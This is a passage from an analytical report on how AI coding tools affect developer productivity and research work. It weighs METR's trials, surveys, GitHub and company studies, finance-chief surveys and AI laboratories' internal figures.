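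Agents working in parallel made time hard to record. A developer might spend 10 minutes instructing an agent, 40 minutes on something else while it runs, and 10 minutes checking the result. The task took an hour by the clock but only 20 minutes of the developer's attention. If it would also have taken an hour by hand, measuring clock time shows no saving, while measuring attention shows a saving of two-thirds. Some developers also reported that the finished work differed between conditions, for instance in how many tests they wrote, so tasks that took the same time didn't always produce the same work.

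METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. That seems right for the missing developers and tasks, but it is less clear which way the timing errors bias the estimates. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR says in the same passage that newer models bring "material acceleration" and that its trial method is "now unreliable". Both statements can be true, but the claim of acceleration rests partly on a judgment about data that METR doesn't have.

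### How much the missing work could matter

METR published the data, and the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used it to see how unevenly AI helped. TFD fitted a regression of the kind METR seems to have used:

log(time taken) = a + b × log(forecast time without AI) + c × (1 if AI was allowed, otherwise 0)

The forecast adjusts for differences in task length. The change in time with AI is eᶜ − 1. For all 57 developers together, TFD found that tasks took 6% less time with AI.

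The time saving was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This supports METR's suspicion, because it suggests that developers could tell in advance where AI would help and so could have withheld those tasks. But the support is weak, since TFD gives no margins of error and chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimenting, partly because it produced a larger difference. In a separate calculation, the time saving was 25% for the developer AI helped most.

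TFD then assumed that half of the developers and tasks were missing and that they resembled the best cases in the data, which raised the overall saving to about 20%. Half is probably too high, because METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld at least some tasks, not the share of tasks withheld. But the missing tasks may also have larger savings than any the trial recorded. AI saves 90% of the time on a task that takes two hours with it and 20 without. If one task in ten were like that, and all tasks took equally long by hand, the average saving would rise from 6% to about 14%. TFD offers the 20% only as a rough idea of how much selection could matter.

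### Comparing the change with time horizons

The developers who took part in both trials are the closest METR has to a repeated measurement. Their tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it in the first trial and 0.82 times as long in the second, a fall of about 31% in the ratio. Over roughly the same period, the longest time horizon METR had measured rose from about one hour, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, which is 2.3 doublings. Taken at face value, the ratio fell by about 15% with each doubling of the horizon.

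That rate is very uncertain. If we treat METR's ranges as 95% intervals with independent errors, the fall could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Each doubling of the horizon would then reduce the time taken by between 2% and 26%. Two more doublings would bring the ratio from 0.82 to 0.79 at the low end of that range and to 0.45 at the high end. Developers would hardly notice a change to 0.79, but at 0.45 they would be more than twice as fast as without AI.

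The two estimates also cover different groups, since the 1.19 comes from all 16 developers in the first trial and the 0.82 comes from the ten who returned. If AI had slowed the other six more than it slowed these ten, part of the fall would be due to their absence. If it had slowed the six less, the fall among the ten would be larger than 31%. Both datasets are public, so anyone could check this by recalculating the first trial's result for the ten alone.

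The new recruits' ratio of 0.96 implies a smaller fall, about 19%, but they worked in different projects, so their results don't settle the matter. If missing context explains the slowdown of early 2025, developers in smaller and newer projects should have gained more from AI than the veterans did. The estimates suggest they gained less, but the intervals overlap so much that noise could easily explain the difference.

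Even the rise in the horizon is uncertain, because the trial ran for months. When it started, the leading model was GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 wasn't released until November. If developers did most of their tasks with tools of GPT-5's strength, the horizon had doubled only 1.2 times, and each doubling would correspond to a 27% reduction in time instead of 15%. Developers also had more practice with AI by then, which could save time even if the models had not improved.

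The two trials are therefore modest evidence that uplift rose during 2025. The change is in the expected direction, and the missing developers and tasks probably made it look smaller than it was. The trials are almost no evidence about whether uplift kept pace with the horizon, because the results fit both a rapid improvement and one too small to matter.

### Estimates that don't need a group without AI

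If developers won't work without AI, researchers can try to estimate how long their work would have taken without it. METR (2026) did this with 5,305 transcripts that seven of its staff produced in January 2026 using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model read each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts by hand. METR divided this estimate by the time staff spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message.

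The seven people's estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR regards each figure as a soft upper limit on that person's actual speedup. On 34 test cases, the model's time estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human estimates, and usually too long. Transcripts also leave out everything people do without AI. By METR's arithmetic, someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive overall.

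The person with the highest figure usually had more than two agents running at once, while the others mostly used one. In METR's trials, developers did one task at a time, so the trials may have missed gains from running several agents at once. But running more agents can also mean doing more work that was hardly needed. Of eight code changes by one staff member, 3.5 (counting one as half) wouldn't have been made without AI, and these accounted for about 47% of the time all eight would have taken by hand.

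This kind of substitution affects trends as well as levels, as a worked example from METR (2026) shows. An engineer divides an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests, and AI doubles the speed of the pull requests only. The original day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33% on old tasks. The engineer uses the spare time to write more pull requests, and the new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. If the engineer divides time sensibly, the gain in value lies between the two. METR illustrates this with a formula in which value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests.

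| AI's effect on pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| Five times as fast | 67% | 124% | 200% |
| Growth from first row to second | 25% | 58% | 100% |

The last row divides the second multiplier by the first, for example 3.0 by 1.5. The same improvement in the tool looks like a 25% gain on one measure and a 100% gain on another. Transcripts record new tasks, so they will tend to show faster progress than a trial based on old ones, even if neither has errors. METR says its developer trials probably fell between the two, so the mix of tasks could have shifted between trials. For the same reason, Epoch AI treats its model-judged estimate of the effort behind OpenAI's Codex as an upper limit on the time AI saved.

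From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and asked them directly how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answer was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question, compared with 3 times for speed. One version of the value question covered three dates, and the median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and an expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

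The rise from 1.3 to 2 in those answers means that work of the same value takes about 35% less time, which is close to the 31% from the trials. I wouldn't put much weight on the match, because the trial figure could be anything from 5% to 50%, and because people gave their 2025 figure from memory a year later, when they already believed that AI had improved.

Respondents' errors would matter less for the trend if they stayed constant from year to year, but nobody has shown that they do. In the first trial, developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. Applying the same correction to a reported twofold gain would reduce it to about 1.3 times, or a quarter less time, which would fit the second trial's interval. However, the survey asked about value, while the trial measured time.

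METR has doubts about the survey answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Its own staff, who know about the gap between felt and measured speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see public output from two, and was confident that both had overstated the value.

### Why earlier trials don't supply the missing years

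Older randomized trials could extend the series backwards, and most were favourable to AI, but some of their estimates are imprecise. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Among 4,867 developers, those using an assistant that suggested code completions finished 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 points and a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more. The well-known trial of GitHub Copilot on a single set task found that people worked 56% faster, and *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives the interval as 21% to 89%. One early exception is a workplace trial of Copilot, described in RDEL's *How do AI coding tools actually change developer work?*, that found no significant gain in output.

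In order of publication, the best-known trials found that developers using AI were 56% faster on a single self-contained exercise, completed 26% more tasks in company work, and were 19% slower on large open-source projects. The type of work differed in each trial, and the second measured tasks completed rather than time, so the sequence is weak evidence that AI got worse. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counted 187 different productivity indicators in this literature, while a typical study uses five. There is no fixed conversion between most of them.

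The older trials also tested older products. According to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), the productivity studies it reviewed all tested code completion or conversational assistants, not agents. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) applied one method to three generations of tools and estimated cumulative increases in coding activity of 40%, 140% and 180%. Measuring a trend requires a consistent method, which this study has, but the tools were not randomly assigned to developers.

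### Which design could track change

Randomizing by task lets researchers compare each developer's work with and without AI, so a small trial can be fairly precise. But every participant has to give up AI for part of their work, and can see which tasks they might have to do without it.

Randomizing by developer avoids some of this, because a person assigned to use AI has no reason to hold back the tasks that suit it. But anyone assigned to the other group has to give up AI completely, so METR expects more refusals. The estimates are also less precise because developers differ so much. The company trials had a standard error of 10 points even with nearly 5,000 developers.

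When researchers assign a fixed set of tasks, participants cannot withhold any. The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes timing engineers on the same tasks whenever a new model comes out. It estimates that 50 tasks averaging an hour each with AI would cost around $10,000 per model. Different engineers would have to do the tasks each time, because anyone who had seen a task before would be faster. I think this is the most practical way to get a trend, partly because the time without AI would need measuring only rarely. However, the tasks could leak into training data, and a fixed list measures uplift only on old tasks, which understates the gain in value as people move to work that AI has made faster.

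Another option is to compare two AI tools and leave out the group without AI. RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* describes a study in which 20 experienced Copilot users did realistic tasks with both Copilot and an agent called OpenHands, in random order. Researchers could combine a series of such comparisons to estimate change over time. If tasks take 80% as long with one tool as without AI, and 75% as long with a second tool as with the first, then they take 60% as long with the second tool as without AI. Developers would object less to such trials, but errors would accumulate with each added comparison.

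METR doesn't appear to have run another developer trial. Its *Notes* page, with entries up to 16 November 2026, lists none. The most useful new evidence may come from a one-day trial at an Indian IT company, which Bennett and colleagues (2026) registered in August as *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*. They randomly assigned 849 employees to work without AI, 2,977 to use a weaker version of Copilot limited to Claude Haiku, and 2,980 to use a stronger one that also offered Claude Sonnet and Opus. They expected about 5,000 of these 6,806 employees to attend. Everyone faces the same 14 programming tasks, based on an application whose code was never online, and hidden tests mark the results. The company removed existing AI access without warning, and employees learned their group only when they logged in, so their assignment couldn't affect whether they came. The registration,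 last updated on 10 August, gives no results.

The comparison between the weaker and stronger groups takes place on one day, but it could still help explain the trend because it changes the models while holding the tasks, the date and the kind of worker fixed. METR's two trials couldn't do this. If the stronger models raise people's scores much more than the weaker one does, the difference could be used to estimate how much a gain in capability improves people's work. That estimate would probably be too low for everyday programming, because Bennett and colleagues removed every task that the strongest model solved at its first attempt. It would also apply only to passing tests within a few hours, not to getting maintainers to accept the code.

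## Why faster tasks have produced smaller gains in output

Developer trials time single tasks, but a finished product takes many kinds of work, and AI speeds up only some of them. Suppose a share s of the work becomes k times faster and the rest takes as long as before. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − s) + s/k, so the same people can produce more by a factor of

overall gain = 1/((1 − s) + s/k)

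If coding is half the work and becomes three times as fast, output rises by 50%. If coding took no time at all, output would only double, because output can grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s), where s is coding's share of the work.

| Speed of the part AI helps with | Overall gain if that part is 36% of the work | Overall gain if it is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.22 | 1.67 |
| 4 times | 1.37 | 2.50 |
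| 8 times | 1.46 | 3.33 |
| 16 times | 1.51 | 4.00 |
| Unlimited | 1.56 | 5.00 |

In the middle column, successive doublings of speed after the top row raise output by 12%, 7% and 3%. Output can therefore level off while AI keeps improving at a steady rate, and can pick up again when AI starts to help with more of the job. A slowdown in output growth wouldn't by itself contradict the capability trends.

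### From lines of code to software people use

Demirer and colleagues studied three generations of coding tools by following more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who had been active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Interactive agents work alongside the developer, while autonomous agents take a whole task and return a pull request.

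| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – |

In September 2026, MIT Sloan summarised the study as finding up to 180% more coding activity but only 30% more releases. The 180% figure is the sum of all three tools' effects on commits, while the 30% figure adds up the effects on releases for only two of them, because the study has no release estimate for the third, autonomous agents.

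As an illustration, if coding became 2.8 times as fast and output rose 1.3 times, the formula implies that coding was about 36% of the work. Leaving out autonomous agents, so that both figures cover the same tools, raises the share to nearly 40%. Measuring coding by lines instead of commits lowers it to about 25%. The formula also depends on working time, which the study didn't record, and developers can make more commits simply by working longer.

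Demirer and colleagues use a more detailed model, in which each stage combines what the previous stage supplies with human effort:

gain at this stage = [θAᵖ + (1 − θ)]^(1/p), with p = (σ − 1)/σ

Here, A is the gain at the previous stage, and θ is how strongly this stage depends on it. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is how easily extra supply from the previous stage can make up for limited human effort. When σ is 0.5, the formula reduces to the simpler one, with θ in place of s. A θ of 0.75 and a σ of 0.25 fit the autocomplete results best, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the people who check, combine and release it.

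With those values, 228% more code should lead to 54% more files, 30% more commits, 19% more pull requests, 13% more projects and 9% more releases. These predictions are close to the autocomplete column, although a formula with two adjustable values can easily fit five numbers. By the same calculation, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9.5%. Interactive agents raised them by 20%, with a standard error of 2.6 points. If the model is roughly right, agents must also help with the later stages, which would explain their much larger effect on pull requests. However, the effect on releases differed by tool, at 29% for Claude Code and close to zero for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex.

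The gain shrinks again between release and use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level, and releases on Google's Android store recovered modestly after a long decline. Releases on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, didn't accelerate. But the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the three stores with usage data. Use was measured by ratings on iPhones and by downloads elsewhere.

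A growing share of new apps also found almost no audience. On iPhones, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence that the extra apps aren't serving people's tastes better, but the number of apps with at least ten ratings could have risen even as their share fell. If the number of new apps doubled over that period, that number would have risen by a third. The flat total is stronger evidence that users have gained little so far, though the data include barely a year of apps released since coding agents arrived, and new apps can take longer than three months to find an audience.

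### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

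The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. These averages include unmerged requests and leave out developers in months when they opened none. Merged requests per engineer, the company's target, rose by a factor of 2.31.

Some of that rise would have happened without AI. To estimate AI's part, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with coworkers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at April 2026 levels of use. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, put the average effect at 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate the gain because it grows with use. All three estimates are positive but they differ widely, so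 the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. These rates are less reassuring because review also changed. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

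The doubling of pull requests at the company is compatible with the small rise in releases found in the GitHub study. There, the three kinds of tool together raised pull requests about 2.5 times, but most of that gain had disappeared by the release stage. He and colleagues didn't measure releases or revenue, so what the company delivered to its customers may have grown much less than its pull requests did.

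### Testing the explanations

Limited capacity for review is the explanation with the most direct support. After adjusting for size, author and month, He and colleagues found that AI-written code changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. But the company kept up by having software do much of the review, so the limit could be relaxed. Coordination may matter too. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, where a change may have to fit with much more existing code. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, which could explain part of the difference.

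The extra apps have already reached the stores, so review can't explain why people don't use them. A better explanation is that they are less valuable, although many new apps competing for the same attention would have a similar effect. Inside the company, the evidence suggests that the extra work wasn't of lower value. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes also grew faster than pull requests as a whole. Neither result shows that the added code was useful, because AI tends to write longer code. This tendency also inflates the GitHub figures for lines and files, so some of the output that appears to be lost between writing code and releasing it may never have been useful.

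If companies need time to reorganise, gains should grow with experience. At the company He and colleagues studied, the gain was 1.51 times after three months of use and 1.99 times after nine. Better models could also have produced this pattern, and the study can't separate the two explanations. When He and colleagues tested for the effect of an invented model release in August 2025, it appeared to be as large as the effects of real releases.

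Demirer and colleagues have better evidence on this point, because they looked separately at people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The effect on commits fell and levelled off while Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out. Practice alone should have produced a steadier rise. This is one of the few signs in field data that coding activity increases as models improve, although other things may have changed in the same months.

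Quality is harder to assess because both studies measure it only indirectly. If AI helps developers make better software, counting releases understates the benefit. But AI could also add faults that take months to appear. A study by He and colleagues found that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it wouldn't show whether code is slowly becoming harder to maintain. That concern is reasonable because project maintainers in METR's review study would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed automatic tests.

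There is little sign that developers used the gain to make their work easier. By the end, those at the company were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours had risen from 7% to 11%. The extra days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026) describes an eight-month study of another technology company, with about 200 workers, where AI also didn't reduce the workload. Other occupations may differ. Fisher (2025) reports a survey in which AI saved workers 2.8% of their time, about 13 minutes a day, with no visible change yet in earnings or hours. Workers could easily spend those minutes on breaks or less hurried work.

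### What firms report

Effects can look much smaller across a whole group of developers than among those who adopt a particular tool. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Using AI to Code?*, estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the US and had raised developers' output, measured by online code contributions, by 3.6%. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* dates that gain to the end of 2024 and reports that only experienced programmers benefited. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete raised its adopters' commits by 36%, with the largest gains among the least active developers. The methods and groups differ, but the contrast is a reason not to apply adopters' results to a whole industry.

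For the wider economy, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 734 finance chiefs near the end of 2025. Most belonged to a panel run by the Atlanta and Richmond Federal Reserve banks and Duke University. The Atlanta Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace* (2026) reports 603 responses from that panel, collected between 11 November and 16 December.

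Baslandze and colleagues asked finance chiefs how much AI had changed revenue and employment, then subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue to estimate the change in revenue per worker. By this measure, AI raised productivity by 0.6% in 2025, and the finance chiefs expected it to add 1.8% in 2026. When asked directly about output per worker, they gave higher figures for 2025, averaging about 1.7% at smaller firms and 2.1% at firms with 500 or more employees.

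Baslandze and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects a delay between working better and earning more. They point out that the finance chiefs' direct answers for 2025 are close to the revenue-based figure for 2026. This is weak evidence of a delay, because the 2026 figure is a forecast. The finance chiefs may instead be overestimating the gains, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

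The survey's figures are also less precise than they look, because respondents chose from ranges such as "1 to 5%", which the researchers converted to midpoints. If a fifth of firms chose that range and the rest chose no change, the average would be 0.6%. A separate survey of 6,000 executives in four countries suggests that such a split is plausible. TBPN Digest's *Fed research reveals 80% of firms report no AI productivity impact* (2026) argues that the 80% figure is misleading, partly because firms that hadn't yet changed their hiring plans were counted as having felt no impact.

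Low spending is one reason to expect small effects in most firms. The median small firm planned to spend $357 per employee on AI for all of 2026, and the median large firm planned to spend $258. At the company in He and colleagues' study, developers were each using $856 worth of Claude Code a month by April 2026. That company had nearly ideal conditions for AI, so its results are weak evidence of what a typical firm should have gained by now.

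Firms' productivity gains also can't be added up to get the national gain. In the survey, productivity rose most at firms that used AI to improve products or reach customers. Some of their added revenue may have come from competitors, which would raise one firm's revenue per worker and lower another's without increasing total output.

### Whether national statistics could show the effect

Official productivity figures combine AI's effect with everything else that changes output per hour. Suppose productivity growth typically differs from its long-run average by one percentage point in a given year. An AI effect of 0.6 points, the survey's estimate for 2025, would be well within that normal variation. Averaging over n years reduces the variation to 1/√n points, so an AI effect of 0.6 points every year would be twice the variation only after about 11 years.

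The finance chiefs expected an extra 1.8 points for 2026, which would be nearly twice the noise in a single year. After two such years, the gain would be more than two and a half times the noise. If the forecast is right and the gains add up across firms, official data could start to show the effect once the full-year figures for 2026 and 2027 are available. But the data wouldn't show that AI was the cause. Building data centres also adds to economic growth, even before anyone becomes more productive by using them.

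AI's effect on employment may also be difficult to detect in aggregate statistics, according to Baslandze and colleagues. The finance chiefs' answers imply that AI would reduce US employment by about 500,000 in 2026, which is less than 0.4% of the workforce.

Some economists expect the overall effect to stay small for years. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of "weak links", the slow tasks that hold back everything that depends on them. By the partial speed-up formula, even unlimited free software would raise total output by only about 2% if software accounts for 2% of the economy.

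Jones and Tonetti built a growth model around this idea and fitted it to past automation in the US. They predict that output will be 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060, according to the abstract as quoted by the blog Marginal Revolution (2026). The 2040 figure amounts to less than 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year, which would take about half a century to detect with the same noise as before.

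*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. National data can't yet show which side is right. A year or two without a visible effect would count against an immediate boom, but it would fit both the slow acceleration that Jones and Tonetti predict and a much faster acceleration that starts only when AI can do most of the remaining tasks.

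## Whether AI laboratories' own research work follows the capability trend

Capability scores are most likely to predict real work inside the companies that build the models, because their staff can use new models before anyone else, can spend heavily on them, and do a lot of software work, which suits the models well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The November update to *Research acceleration* reports that by October the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. Developers at the company in He and colleagues' study used about a third of that amount in a month.

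### Shares, multiples and rates at Anthropic

Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into production in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's code and because ordinary software generated some of the remaining lines.

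The typical engineer also merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At face value, the lines not credited to Claude (up to 20% of the new total) could therefore be as much as 1.6 times an engineer's total output in 2024. Either the tracking misses a lot, or most of Claude's code added to what people were already producing. So an 80% share of the code doesn't mean Claude took over 80% of the engineers' old work. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

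Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The speed-up depends on how slow the original code is. If the fastest possible version takes one minute, a 52-fold speed-up is possible only if the original takes at least 52 minutes. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up in real training.

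In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, notes that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of tasks but completed none autonomously. Ratings with only a few levels can jump when capability improves slightly. If a slight improvement moved a quarter of the tasks from "collaborates" to "leads", the share Claude led would rise from 1% to 26%, even if staff saved little extra time.

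The table sets these figures beside staff estimates and the growth of Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The October estimate and the index result come from a METR investigation, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

| Measure at Anthropic | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
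| Research and development led by Claude | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Speed-up on the training-code test | 3 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity gain | 4 times (median), March 2026 | 12 times (average), October 2026 |
| Growth of the capability index | Rate before October 2025 | 1.9 times that rate since then |

Only the last row measures the pace of progress. All the others could rise while the pace stayed the same, if progress were limited by something that AI didn't speed up, such as computing power for experiments. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck. By the partial speed-up formula, making about half of the work 12 times faster would make the work as a whole only 1.9 times faster. All five rows can therefore be accurate, although the staff estimates are the least reliable, since they came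 from informal Slack polls that METR treated as very weak evidence.

### OpenAI's record of real research tasks

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate. In the same post, OpenAI said that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

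The post also charted how often agents succeeded on researchers' real tasks from January to July, with the tasks grouped by how long a person would need. Naam estimated from this chart that agents had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes without human help, and he found that July's results were similar to those for the whole period. Agents succeeded unaided on only 86% of tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Using Epoch AI's rule that the horizon doubles with every five ECI points, Naam expected 80% horizons of about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, or 16 and 44 times his estimate from the chart.

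Part of this gap arises because people who know a project finish its tasks faster. METR's contractors took about ten times as long as maintainers on the same code, and OpenAI's tasks come from experts working on their own projects. METR estimates an 80% horizon of about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 12 times Naam's 15 minutes, so a tenfold effect from familiarity would explain most of that difference. The 11-hour figure is an extrapolation from the ECI, and nobody has measured it. OpenAI's data also count a task as unaided only if nobody stepped in, even though the agent might sometimes have recovered without help.

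Naam also concludes that the horizon hardly grew, which matters more for the pace of progress. But OpenAI wrote that success rates "generally increased" over the same months in several length brackets. Its November update gives unaided success rates for two of these brackets, enough for a rough check. The last two rows below come from applying the time-horizon formula to those rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the brackets.

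| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat more slowly than METR's recent trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Naam and OpenAI could therefore both be right, because agents got much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones. The success curve also became less steep, with its slope falling from 0.69 to 0.46, so METR's 50% standard, which Marcus criticizes, would affect the measured pace of progress as well as the level.

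However, the 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in success rates. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would hardly change. Some failures are also unrelated to task length. If one request in ten is too vague for anyone to complete, an agent must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adjusts for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools and still gets only 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

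The agents' average success rate can also rise because researchers change which tasks they hand over. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), they succeeded on 72% of technical questions. If monitoring grew from 50% to 70% of a workload and the rest was writing serving code, the average would rise from 52% to 63% even if the agents hadn't improved.

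This concern is realistic because OpenAI's September post listed technical help and monitoring among the uses that had grown notably since January. But the bias could also be in the opposite direction if researchers responded to better agents by giving them harder tasks of the same length. OpenAI could separate these effects by having old and new models attempt the same sample of past tasks.

### Research without a fixed score

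Agents do best at research when they have a number to improve. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents and two human researchers looked for ways to have a weaker model supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

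Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without a fixed score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The papers' findings weren't online, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent had six days, web access, $3,000 of model use and further credits for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

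The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions close to those of the original authors, then dismissed them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. AI reviewers never accepted either paper in dozens of rounds of revision. They raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

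Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result is unlikely to be specific to one model or its software. Two questions are a small sample, though, and the authors knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months on their questions, so the study doesn't measure how a person would have done in six days. It is good evidence that passing coding tests doesn't guarantee sound research judgment, but it covers only one moment and doesn't measure whether that judgment is improving. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers.

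Anthropic has measured its models' research judgment over time. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model judged the suggestions, knowing how the session had ended. It preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model to the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The absolute figures overstate the models' judgment because Anthropic picked moments when the human had made a mistake. When the researcher's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise is more informative, but a Claude judge may favour choices that resemble its own.

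Most of the important ideas at OpenAI still come from people. iXBT reports that researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas together with Codex, and one credited Codex with important insights.

### Whether progress itself has sped up

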